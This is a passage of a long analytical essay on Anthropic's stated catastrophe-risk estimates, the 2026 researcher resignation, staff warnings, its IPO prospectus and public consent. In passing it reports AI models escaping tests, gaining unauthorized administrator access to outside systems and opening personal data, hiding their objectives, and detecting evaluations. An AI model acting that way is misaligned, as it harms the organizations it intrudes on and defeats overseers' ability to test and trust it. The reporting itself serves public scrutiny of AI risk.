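Amodei did not attach a three-year period to his 25 percent, so the 9.1 percent is an illustration, not his estimate. Three years is also a pessimistic choice, because he expects many of powerful AI's effects on society to come a few years after the technology itself, and a catastrophe might too. The risk is also unlikely to be spread evenly over the years. In his swarm example, the possible damage grows as AI gets more capable, which would put more of the danger in the later years.

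Concentrating the same total risk into fewer years matters partly because people learn from accidents. If the danger builds over thirty years, a small disaster in the fifth can lead to laws that prevent a large one in the twentieth, as has happened with aircraft. Over three years, there may be time for only one such lesson. Delay helps only if people use the extra time to make a catastrophe less likely. Amodei argues that researchers could use it to improve alignment, and that even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

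### If the forecasts are wrong or self-serving

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and sat beside Amodei at Davos, expects powerful AI later than Amodei does. He gave a 50 percent chance that AI will have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. According to Versolexis, he thinks programming and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the answer quickly, whereas a chemist may have to run an experiment to check a prediction. He thinks coming up with the question or theory is harder still, and suspects there are "one or two missing ingredients" for that. He thinks AI may be able to complete the cycle of self-improvement without people, but considers this still unknown.

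Amodei and Hassabis disagree mainly about whether skills that AI learns on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that are hard to check. Amodei told Patel that they already do to a substantial degree. AI's mathematical breakthroughs in 2026 can't settle this, because Hassabis also expected AI to advance first in mathematics. Better evidence would come from a field where AI has to choose which problem to work on. According to Noahpinion, frontier models show signs of improving quickly at this, but the evidence is less clear than it is for programming.

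Others are more doubtful. In June, Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors, and Scientific American covered the skeptical response in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), recalls that the same people worried in 2019 about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that now looks quaint. It also calls a pause "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made a similar complaint. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei vehemently denied accusations that he wants to control the AI industry.

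These complaints are about pauses and control of the industry, but short forecasts can be self-serving too. Investors will pay more for a company that may be two years from building a "country of geniuses" than for one that is twenty years away. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power if powerful AI was so near. This is a good test of sincerity, because a company that believed its own forecasts would be expected to spend accordingly. The test isn't decisive, because a company that borrows heavily in expectation of revenue in 2027 could go bankrupt if the revenue comes in 2029, and a sincere forecaster would allow for that.

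If the forecasts are wrong, people are in less danger for now. A 25 percent risk spread over thirty years averages under 1 percent a year and leaves time to pass laws and hold elections. The total risk would also fall if researchers used the extra years well, or if powerful AI never came. But the charge rests on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Like the driver who suspects his brakes, they could be at fault even if the danger proved not to exist.

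If Amodei doesn't believe his own forecasts, he is misleading investors and governments, which is a different wrong from knowingly exposing people to an imminent danger. More likely, he believes them partly because they suit him. He would then still be acting on a sincere belief that the danger is near, and the charge of recklessness would apply in full.

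## The September 2026 resignation and the staff estimates that followed

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher gave up his shares in the company, and several colleagues publicly agreed with him. These actions made it easier to judge whether people at Anthropic believe their own warnings.

### Coxon's argument

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the whole thread. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person.

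Much of Coxon's thread is about why people who fear AI keep building it. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not really taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, he said, but they think nobody else will act responsibly and conclude that they must get there first. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He wrote that trying to solve alignment at racing speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

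According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work was real but inadequate to the pressure on it. He told a reporter for Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped his colleagues justify pushing ahead.

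Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal, who had interviewed Coxon, said on PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, but decided within a few months that no company could develop AI safely, given the competition between companies and with China.

By Coxon's argument, Anthropic could be the most careful company in the race and still be wrong to take part, if there was a way to avoid racing. He thought there might be, and was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down together, especially after OpenAI models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. He added that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

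This is the weakest part of his case. Ramkumar said a slowdown agreed between the United States and China "seems like a long shot right now". If no such agreement is possible, Coxon's former colleagues do have to choose between racing and leaving the race to others, which weakens his objection to their choice.

Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but tell him privately that they are afraid. He named nobody, and outsiders can't check private conversations. If he is right, AI executives' public estimates may be lower than their private ones.

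He had talked to many colleagues before leaving. According to The Bhutanese, he found broad agreement that the industry's course carried significant risks, and an "atmosphere of almost resignation". People had accepted that the race was happening and were trying to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

### Hubinger, Marks and Benton

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it.

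Hubinger was talking about future systems. GDN Online reported that he considered the risk from existing models "low" and worried that AI might soon improve itself until it became an existential threat. He did not explain how it would then kill everyone.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also posted a thread. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, noted that Marks was speaking for himself and not for the company. Marks wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In his view, nobody can yet reliably align such systems, and existing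 techniques only push them somewhat in the right direction. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

Hubinger's figure covers only the death of everyone, so his estimate for catastrophe as a whole must be at least as high, and higher if he gives any weight to lasting tyranny or to a loss of control that leaves people alive. If Amodei meant 10 percent for all of these together, he is less worried than Hubinger, who is in charge of alignment science at his company, but the two may roughly agree if he meant 25 percent.

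Hubinger also gave a time frame, which Amodei never has, and it is short enough that most people now alive would be exposed to the risk. Hubinger's ten years run to 2036, whereas Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 percent chance by 2036 implies a little over 4 percent by the end of 2030. That figure would be lower if the danger grows as models improve, which Hubinger seems to expect. A 4 percent chance is still enough to support Coxon's claim, because he wrote only that AI "could" kill everyone by then.

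Hubinger's admission about alignment may matter more than his estimate. He reported that Anthropic doesn't yet have a method for aligning superintelligence. Amodei has argued that the right choices can make the risks very small, but developers can't choose a method that nobody has found. A defender can answer that Anthropic still has time to find one, since the risk from current models is low. That answer works only if the company would hold off building superintelligence until it had a plan.

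These were the opinions of a few people, and all of those who replied work on safety. People who choose that work are probably more worried than engineers who build products. The Next Web pointed out that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, not a company forecast. But on television, Ramkumar paraphrased Hubinger's "I personally think" as "We think".

Marks's remark about seniority doesn't fit everyone either. Benjamin Mann, one of the founders, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0 to 10 percent in July 2025, although he may have become more pessimistic since. If senior staff are generally more worried, it could be that they see more of the unreleased models, or that the earliest employees joined because they were already worried. Only the first explanation would make their fear good evidence of danger.

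Researchers elsewhere had given comparable figures for years. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second answer should not have been higher than the first. The researchers' estimates evidently depended on the wording of the question, and Hubinger's may be just as rough.

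Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Semafor notes he had long believed AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

### Doubting the danger and blaming the builders

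Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, thinks Hubinger is wrong about superintelligence but still finds Anthropic's behavior outrageous. In a follow-up to his first essay on the affair, he wrote that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he was appalled that employees of an American company would say they were building something that might kill everyone and keep building it.

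The two views are consistent, because the charge against Anthropic starts from what its leaders believe. But Newport exaggerates what the researchers wrote by treating their warning as a threat. He also reports that they "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but Hubinger's reply contains no such declaration, and Marks was explaining why companies carry on.

Newport's own account of the danger is narrower. An AI agent, he says, is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents without trouble. He thinks agents become dangerous when developers give them hacking tools, remove the model's safeguards, put few limits on what they can do, and leave them running unsupervised for days. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop working on agents of this type with "essentially zero impact on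 their projected revenue".

If Newport is right about the revenue, Anthropic can't cite commercial pressure as a reason for continuing. But he probably underestimates how much the companies would lose by stopping. Amodei describes powerful AI as able to work alone for weeks, and much of its value would come from that. According to Nolan, the models took their unauthorized actions during tests of their ability to hack, so if the companies stopped running agents this way, they would also lose a means of finding out how dangerous their models are. Newport's proposal is better as an argument against giving models these abilities at all.

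Some people who take the danger more seriously agree with him on the moral question. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. Amodei had already faced questions about planes, but this version adds two details from Hubinger's post. The speaker is in charge of safety, and he admits that he has no solution. The comparison also keeps Hubinger's distinction between current and future models, because the plane about to take off may be safe.

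The comparison with Boeing is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, because Hubinger's 10 percent is the total risk from AI, including AI built by other companies. An equivalent estimate from Boeing's head of safety would cover every manufacturer's aircraft. The comparison is also too lenient on Anthropic, because passengers can choose not to fly, while people cannot opt out of the risk from AI.

Axios also partly excuses the number, saying that inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. That would explain why researchers quote such odds so calmly. An airline passenger given the same odds would still want the manufacturer to find out whether the plane was safe before tickets went on sale.

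The Next Web was gentler, concluding that the episode had exposed "not hypocrisy but a trap". Everyone involved seems to believe the risk is real, and each thinks that stopping alone would give the lead to whoever worries least. Hubinger found this reasoning good enough to keep working at Anthropic, but Coxon did not. The trap explains why sincere people keep building AI, but whether it justifies them depends on how much safer Anthropic makes the race by staying in it.

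### Fear marketing

Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. Axios reported that observers widely saw it as either "a nightmare communications gaffe" or deliberate fear marketing.

One form of the accusation is that frightening claims make the product sound powerful and raise the company's valuation. The other is that they lead to regulation that large companies can afford and smaller ones can't, which David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, calls regulatory capture. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) had made the same complaint the previous November, after Amodei argued for regulation on the CBS program 60 Minutes.

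Neither account fits Coxon well. Anthropic's employees had to stay six months before any of their shares vested, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. If he had stayed two more months, he would have owned shares in a company that, according to Nolan, might go public at nearly $2 trillion.

Money is an implausible motive, even though he still owns shares in OpenAI. If he had wanted to raise their price, he would hardly have accused the company of failing to grasp the stakes or suggested a temporary ban on improving models. He may have had other motives, such as attention.

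Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so his sacrifice doesn't show that they were sincere. What they wrote is better evidence. An advertisement based on fear would normally present the company as having the answer, but Hubinger told prospective investors and regulators that Anthropic had no plan for the hardest part of the problem. That would be a strange way to advertise shortly before a share sale, even if perhaps a few investors heard only that the technology was powerful.

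Others had also been voicing these fears for years, so Anthropic's people can't have invented them for a share sale in late 2026. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril".

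A skeptic can reply that AI companies were raising money from private investors throughout those years, so frightening talk was always useful to them. The record doesn't rule that out, but it does show that people kept repeating the warnings after they left, when they had less reason to help their old employers. Alarm can also hurt the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that in August Amodei was denying he was to blame for the public's sense of doom about AI.

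The size of the audience is poor evidence for either side. Coxon's announcement drew more than 150 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's post and about a million for Sharma's. Yet Gizmodo called it "not-at-all breaking news", and Coxon agreed that he had revealed no secrets. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since public opposition to AI data centers had hardened during 2026. He also describes what economists call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more people hear it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Cascades are also hard to plan, which is another reason to doubt that anyone at Anthropic staged this one.

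### Amodei's answer on CBS

Anthropic issued no immediate response to the resignation. Amodei answered on September 13, when Jo Ling Kent interviewed him for CBS's *Sunday Morning*. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he called the pace of AI development a "warning sign" and said "we need to slow down". *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, by the Chinese journalist 龙, translates much of the interview.

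Kent began by asking Amodei how likely AI was to kill everyone. Hubinger had given a number for this within the past week, but Amodei did not. He said he would rather talk about what people could do than about probabilities, since the chance of disaster would be very low if developers built AI in the right way and very high if they didn't. This is a reasonable point about how the risk works, but it doesn't answer Kent's question, because Amodei's estimate would also depend on how likely he thinks developers are to build AI in the right way.

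He was franker in other answers. He told Kent that the risks were real and that the industry had lied to people for too long by showing the technology in the best possible light, but he claimed that Anthropic had never done so. That claim is hard to reconcile with Coxon's remark about executives who soften their words, unless Coxon meant other companies. Amodei volunteered an estimate of 25 percent in 2025, which few chief executives would have done, but he avoided giving a figure in the week when the public most wanted one.

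When Kent raised the accusation of gambling, Amodei replied that Coxon had also called Anthropic the most responsible of the major companies. He said that he and Coxon were describing the same structural dilemma. His plan was meant to resolve it by placing outside evaluators in AI companies, agreeing on common safety standards and involving the government.

Amodei and Coxon do agree about the race, and Coxon was less critical of Anthropic in his interviews than in his thread. But Amodei left out the part of Coxon's criticism that applies to him. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and he treated joining the race as a gamble that Anthropic had chosen to take. A "structural dilemma" sounds more like something that happened to Anthropic. The two men also want different remedies. Amodei told Kent that slowing down meant Anthropic had to test each more advanced model properly,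 not that it would stop releasing them.

Near the end, Kent asked Amodei how much personal responsibility he felt. Amodei talked about his father, who died of hepatitis C when treatment cured about 40 percent of patients. A few years later, a new drug raised the rate to 95 percent. Amodei had also had early-stage cancer, which he thought might have killed him if he had gotten it in 1950. He said these experiences made him feel the weight of bringing about AI's benefits. He also felt the risks and did not want to be responsible for the harm, which he said was why Anthropic had such strong safeguards.

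The story makes his belief in the benefits easy to understand. It also shows that he counts the lives lost to delay, which a critic who looks only at the chance of catastrophe leaves out. But he was answering a question about humanity's survival, and the safeguards he described to Kent in most detail were against people using Claude to make biological weapons. Those safeguards do little about Hubinger's worry, which was superintelligence that nobody knows how to align.

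Amodei added that the matter was bigger than him or his company. He wanted to find a way for everyone to have a say, and he didn't want people to feel powerless or to think that a few companies were doing as they pleased. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, had already reported Amodei's view that AI leaders, including himself, should not be in charge of the technology's future.

It is less clear what people would have a say in. Kent asked Amodei about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Amodei opposed a complete ban because he found it unacceptable to give up the medical cures for good and expected other countries, including authoritarian ones, to build the technology anyway. He is as entitled to that opinion as any voter, but his company is already acting on it, and his plan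 gives evaluators, companies and governments a role but gives the public no direct way to refuse.

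## The stock-market prospectus that warned of existential risk

Six weeks after the CBS interview, Anthropic described the dangers of AI to potential investors in a prospectus, a document that covers a company's business, finances and managers. To sell shares to the American public, a company must file one with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets. Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed, and that it would offer the shares only through a prospectus.

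### Why companies warn their own investors

People selling new shares in a company know far more about it than the buyers do. American law therefore requires the company to disclose what a reasonable buyer would consider important, and buyers can sue if it omits or misstates any of it. The disclosures include a section called "risk factors", which lists what could hurt the business. The usual entries are competition, market demand and the difficulty of developing talent, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

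The SEC reviews what a company discloses but doesn't judge whether its shares are a good investment, so buyers remain free to make a bad one. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has "approved or disapproved" of the shares.

Companies list almost every risk in a prospectus because leaving one out can bring a lawsuit and listing an unnecessary one does little harm. So a warning there is weaker evidence of fear than the same words from an executive in conversation. In another way it is stronger evidence, because lawyers go over every line and the company can't later call it a slip of the tongue.

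Before the filing, The State of AI, a website about the industry, pointed out that the rules for prospectuses were designed for risks whose worst outcome is a financial loss. It expected Anthropic to describe catastrophe as regulatory trouble, damaged reputation and liability. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) includes a satirical version of the risk section, in which management considers the collapse of civilization "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission".

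### How much of the document was about risk

Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus in September. Risk factors took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body, and the description of the business took up 48, according to the Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). By October the risk section had grown to 93 pages out of 335, compared with 38 in the filing of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

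Length is a poor measure of danger, though. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put the section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600, but the second longest, at 50,400, was from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company. Most of Anthropic's section covers ordinary matters such as keeping staff and dealing with regulators. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows AI companies, found that it mentions existential danger only briefly.

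Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic also lists its own stance on safety as a business risk, because it might provoke politicians and regulators. For shareholders, Anthropic's public warnings about AI are therefore another risk to the share price.

### The sentence itself

The most quoted sentence begins "Concerns have been raised", which Anthropic attributes to people "both within our organization" and outside it, among them researchers, regulators and policymakers. They fear that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't build and run them with appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic adds that the danger is greatest if people misuse, copy or weaponize such systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

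Anthropic reports a worry here without quite stating it as its own. Mowshowitz complains about the passive voice, and he has a point, since a reader who knew nothing else would picture a few anxious employees. But the people "within our organization" include the chief executive, Amodei, who signed a public statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

Justin Brown, a commentator, objects in DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) that people who treat the sentence as a confession skip over its condition about safeguards. Anthropic did not write that its AI will end humanity, or even that it probably will if nothing changes. Many people who are relaxed about AI could accept the sentence on its own, since almost any powerful technology is dangerous without appropriate safeguards.

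But other passages in the same filing make the condition less reassuring. Anthropic calls its present safeguards "incomplete" and concedes that people have already got around them, ABC News reported. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage about the company's dependence on its own models, which write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. If those models were misaligned, they could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. Anthropic also says it may get worse at measuring how well aligned its models are, because they are getting better at hiding their objectives. According to the Reuters report, it adds that models may notice when someone is testing them, which limits what the tests can show.

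The catastrophe depends on a lack of appropriate safeguards, and Anthropic isn't sure that it has them or could tell if it didn't. Its models are also becoming more autonomous, which is one of the circumstances specified in the famous sentence. Together these points are considerably more worrying than the sentence alone, but they don't amount to a prediction of disaster, because the sentence is about "sufficiently advanced" systems and today's may not qualify.

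The sentence gives no probability and no date, and "could" fits both a one-in-a-million chance and an even one. Investors learn much less from it than they would from an estimate. In conversation, Amodei had put the chance of things going really badly at 25 percent, and Evan Hubinger had put the chance of all humans dying within a decade above 10 percent. Nolan reported Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent alongside the filing, but she described it as the chance that AI destroys humanity, which is narrower than what he seems to mean.

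The missing number has an innocent explanation. Risk factors rarely include odds, and a company that published an estimate might have to defend it in court. Amodei's estimate was also personal and rough. Even so, the prospectus, Anthropic's most careful public statement about this danger, is less informative than a remark Amodei made on stage.

The State of AI's prediction was half right. Anthropic used the plain words "existential risks to humanity", but listed them among events that could harm its reputation and finances. In a passage that Ortutay quotes, it lists the consequences of models developing faster than their safety measures as safety incidents, intervention by regulators, and harm to its reputation and business.

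One passage on insurance concerns the public more than shareholders. Anthropic writes that a catastrophic incident could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and potentially for the whole insurance industry. Such an incident might bankrupt the company and leave nobody to pay the victims.

### The sale

Anthropic had sold 980 million shares at $83 each by the time trading opened on November 19, according to DMNews, raising $81.3 billion. Ingram (2026) notes in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* that the price was above the earlier range of $70 to $78. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price.

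It is tempting to conclude that investors didn't believe the warning. But the price can't show this, because extinction would make every other investment worthless too. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 25 percent chance that everyone dies. If people survive, a dollar in Anthropic will grow to $1.10 and a dollar in government bonds to $1.04. (The numbers are invented.) Then:

expected value of the share = 0.75 × $1.10 = $0.825

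expected value of the bond = 0.75 × $1.04 = $0.78

Without any risk of extinction, the values would be $1.10 and $1.04. The share is better in both cases, and by the same proportion. An investor choosing between the two can therefore ignore the extinction risk, even if he believes in it. He might spend his money now instead of investing it, but he has no reason to prefer the bond.

If a smaller disaster caused by an Anthropic model bankrupted the company but the rest of the economy survived, bondholders would do better than shareholders. Investors can therefore price the risk to Anthropic, but hardly the risk to everyone.

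### Objections from Warren and Sacks

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei the day after the filing. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) reports that she sent four pages of questions and wanted answers by November 3. She asked how Anthropic could ensure that its technology would not become an existential threat, and how it would justify a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. She wrote that the risks "demand greater scrutiny before they become intertwined with the public capital ...". *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026) adds that she asked whether the company's safety controls matched its models' abilities, and how raising money on the stock market would affect the danger.

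Much of Warren's case would apply to a company that made nothing dangerous. In June she had asked the SEC to delay the SpaceX offering, and *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) lists a questionable valuation, weak governance and harm to retirees among her reasons. *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) makes the financial argument at length. Scherer points to about $895 billion in spending commitments, including at least $582 billion that is owed to five companies and can't be canceled. If revenue doesn't grow fast enough to cover these commitments, he expects workers, small investors and retirees to bear the losses.

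Scherer's worry is serious, but it is about people losing savings. A safer balance sheet would fully resolve it without addressing anyone's fear of an engineered pandemic. Warren's questions about safety controls are broader because they concern people who will never own a share.

On September 10, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and before any public filing was available, Perfil's *David Sacks exige investigar a Anthropic y frenar su salida a bolsa* (2026) reported that David Sacks wanted Anthropic investigated and its share sale stopped. Sacks has long accused the company of using fear for political advantage, yet he took a frightened researcher's claims as grounds for a pause. The demand makes sense even if Coxon was wrong, because buyers needed to know whether they were about to finance something reckless. Investigators with the power to question executives could also have tested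 Coxon's claim that the executives are more afraid in private than in public.

The sale went ahead ten weeks later. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was in less of a hurry to go public. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reported in September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considered a market debut "ill-advised".

### Tegmark's charge

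Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, thinks Anthropic tells the public one thing and investors another. DMNews quotes him as saying that Anthropic's leaders warn in public of recursive self-improvement but are "pedal to the metal" on it in private. He accuses them of boasting to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage". His institute published the same complaint on the eve of the listing in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

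He also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build the technology it warns about. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they include Nobel and Turing prize winners and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, who wants the field shut down, also signed. Because the signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is, their joint signature is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of any particular risk.

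The filing supports the substance of Tegmark's criticism. Mowshowitz, who does not oppose the company's stated aims, concludes from it that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The charge of secrecy is weaker, because the prospectus is public and discloses both the plan and the danger. The remaining objection is that the company presents the same activity as a reason both to invest and to be afraid.

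Anthropic doesn't consider that a contradiction. Ortutay reports that it presents the share sale as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. In a letter to shareholders, the founders write that they started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. On the day of the listing, Amodei pledged to take as long as safety required. If money from the sale pays for safer AI than the world would otherwise get, investors are helping to protect the public. But according to the Reuters report, Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety research and called the returns on that spending unclear, so investors can't tell how much protection their money buys.

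### Telling people and asking them

Brown's objection comes closest to the charge of imposing risk without consent. He writes that securities law made Anthropic warn the people buying its shares, and that "Nobody asked everyone else."

Suppose a fireworks company discloses in its prospectus that its factory on the edge of a town might explode. An investor in another city reads this, decides that the profits are worth the risk and buys $1,000 of shares. If the factory blows up, he loses only the $1,000, because shareholders aren't liable for a company's debts. The family next door can read the same prospectus, understand it perfectly and think the factory is a terrible idea, but they will still be living beside it.

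The investor consented to his risk because he knew about it and could have refused it. The family also knew about their risk but had no choice, so disclosure did not amount to consent for them. Theories of consent disagree about what else is needed, but it is hard to find one that treats reading a warning as enough.

An AI catastrophe would endanger investors along with everyone else. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at $83 accepted that he might lose his money, but he faces the same chance of dying in a catastrophe as a neighbor who bought none, and selling his shares would not lower it. He has therefore agreed to the financial risk but not obviously to the physical one, although by helping to pay for the work he has also helped expose his neighbor to that physical risk.

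Even the choice to invest is less free than it looks. A worker whose pension is in an index fund, which buys the shares of every company on a list, may come to own part of Anthropic without deciding to. Shareholders who dislike how the company handles the danger can do little beyond selling. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes Anthropic's warning that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. That arrangement limits shareholders' influence, but it may also protect safety from impatient investors, and Mills expects the conflict between safety and investors to grow.

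### What disclosure can still do

A defender can accept all this and answer that disclosure was never meant to be consent. Disclosure is valuable because people can't regulate or protest against a danger they don't know about. A company that held the same beliefs and hid them would leave everyone worse off.

The filing's general warning was old, but it also gave outsiders new details, some of which a regulator can use. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking abilities. In one case, Mills reports, the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information.

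Warren's letter was a quick, direct response to the filing. On the same day, three House Democrats asked Anthropic and four other companies for a list of incidents in which models had escaped control or got past safeguards. They also asked to be told of new incidents within 48 hours, or within 24 if critical infrastructure was involved. 杨 cautions that the two letters were independent, and the House request concerned the industry in general, so the prospectus can't be credited with prompting both.

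The reply is less convincing about what happened next. Trading began only 24 days after the public filing, and 杨 found no sign in late October that Warren's questions had delayed anything. The day before the listing, Warren wrote that Anthropic had failed to answer for the potential threats to retirement savings and the financial system, and that regulators were "asleep at the switch". A minority senator's questions cannot stop a sale, and the SEC's review checks whether investors get an accurate account of the company. The sale never required any official to decide whether the public should bear the risk described in that account.

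## The objection from consent

Well before Anthropic sold its shares, critics were complaining that nobody had asked the public about AI. Most blame the whole industry, or the governments that let it continue, and only a few have singled out Anthropic.

### Who makes the objection

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" and called this "a total dereliction of duty" (Fortune, 2026). In Russian roulette, one bullet in six chambers gives about a 17 percent chance of death, which is near the middle of Amodei's range. Unlike the companies Russell describes, people who play Russian roulette normally risk only their own lives.

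Russell has more sympathy for the executives. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he marvels that they put the odds of extinction from a technology they are building at between 10 and 50 percent. He thinks they are "really quite terrified" and can't get out of the race.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compares building superintelligence to an experiment on people who never agreed to take part. He thinks nobody could give informed consent to it, because nobody can predict or explain what such a system would do. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he likens lasting control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, a summary of his views, quotes him as saying that he spent at least five years trying to make AI safe before concluding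 that it was impossible.

His point about informed consent goes too far. Neither the first heart transplant patient nor his surgeon could know the real odds, but the patient could still consent because he knew that the operation was new and might kill him. If people understood that nobody can predict superintelligence, they could likewise decide whether to accept it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares least need an argument from consent. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whichever company built it. Hardly anyone would agree to that, and no benefit could make up for it. The protest movement PauseAI also addresses all developers. It wants them to stop training the most powerful systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

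In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. On the first day, he left a letter for Amodei with the security guard in the lobby. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that he planned to continue until Amodei agreed to meet him. He objected that Anthropic was building something that "their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk". Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, quotes a broader accusation he made on the ninth day: "None of these companies have a right to do what they're doing."

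Reichstadter's version of the objection relies on Amodei having said openly what he believes. An executive who believed the same things but kept quiet would be harder to accuse, even though the people around him would be no safer.

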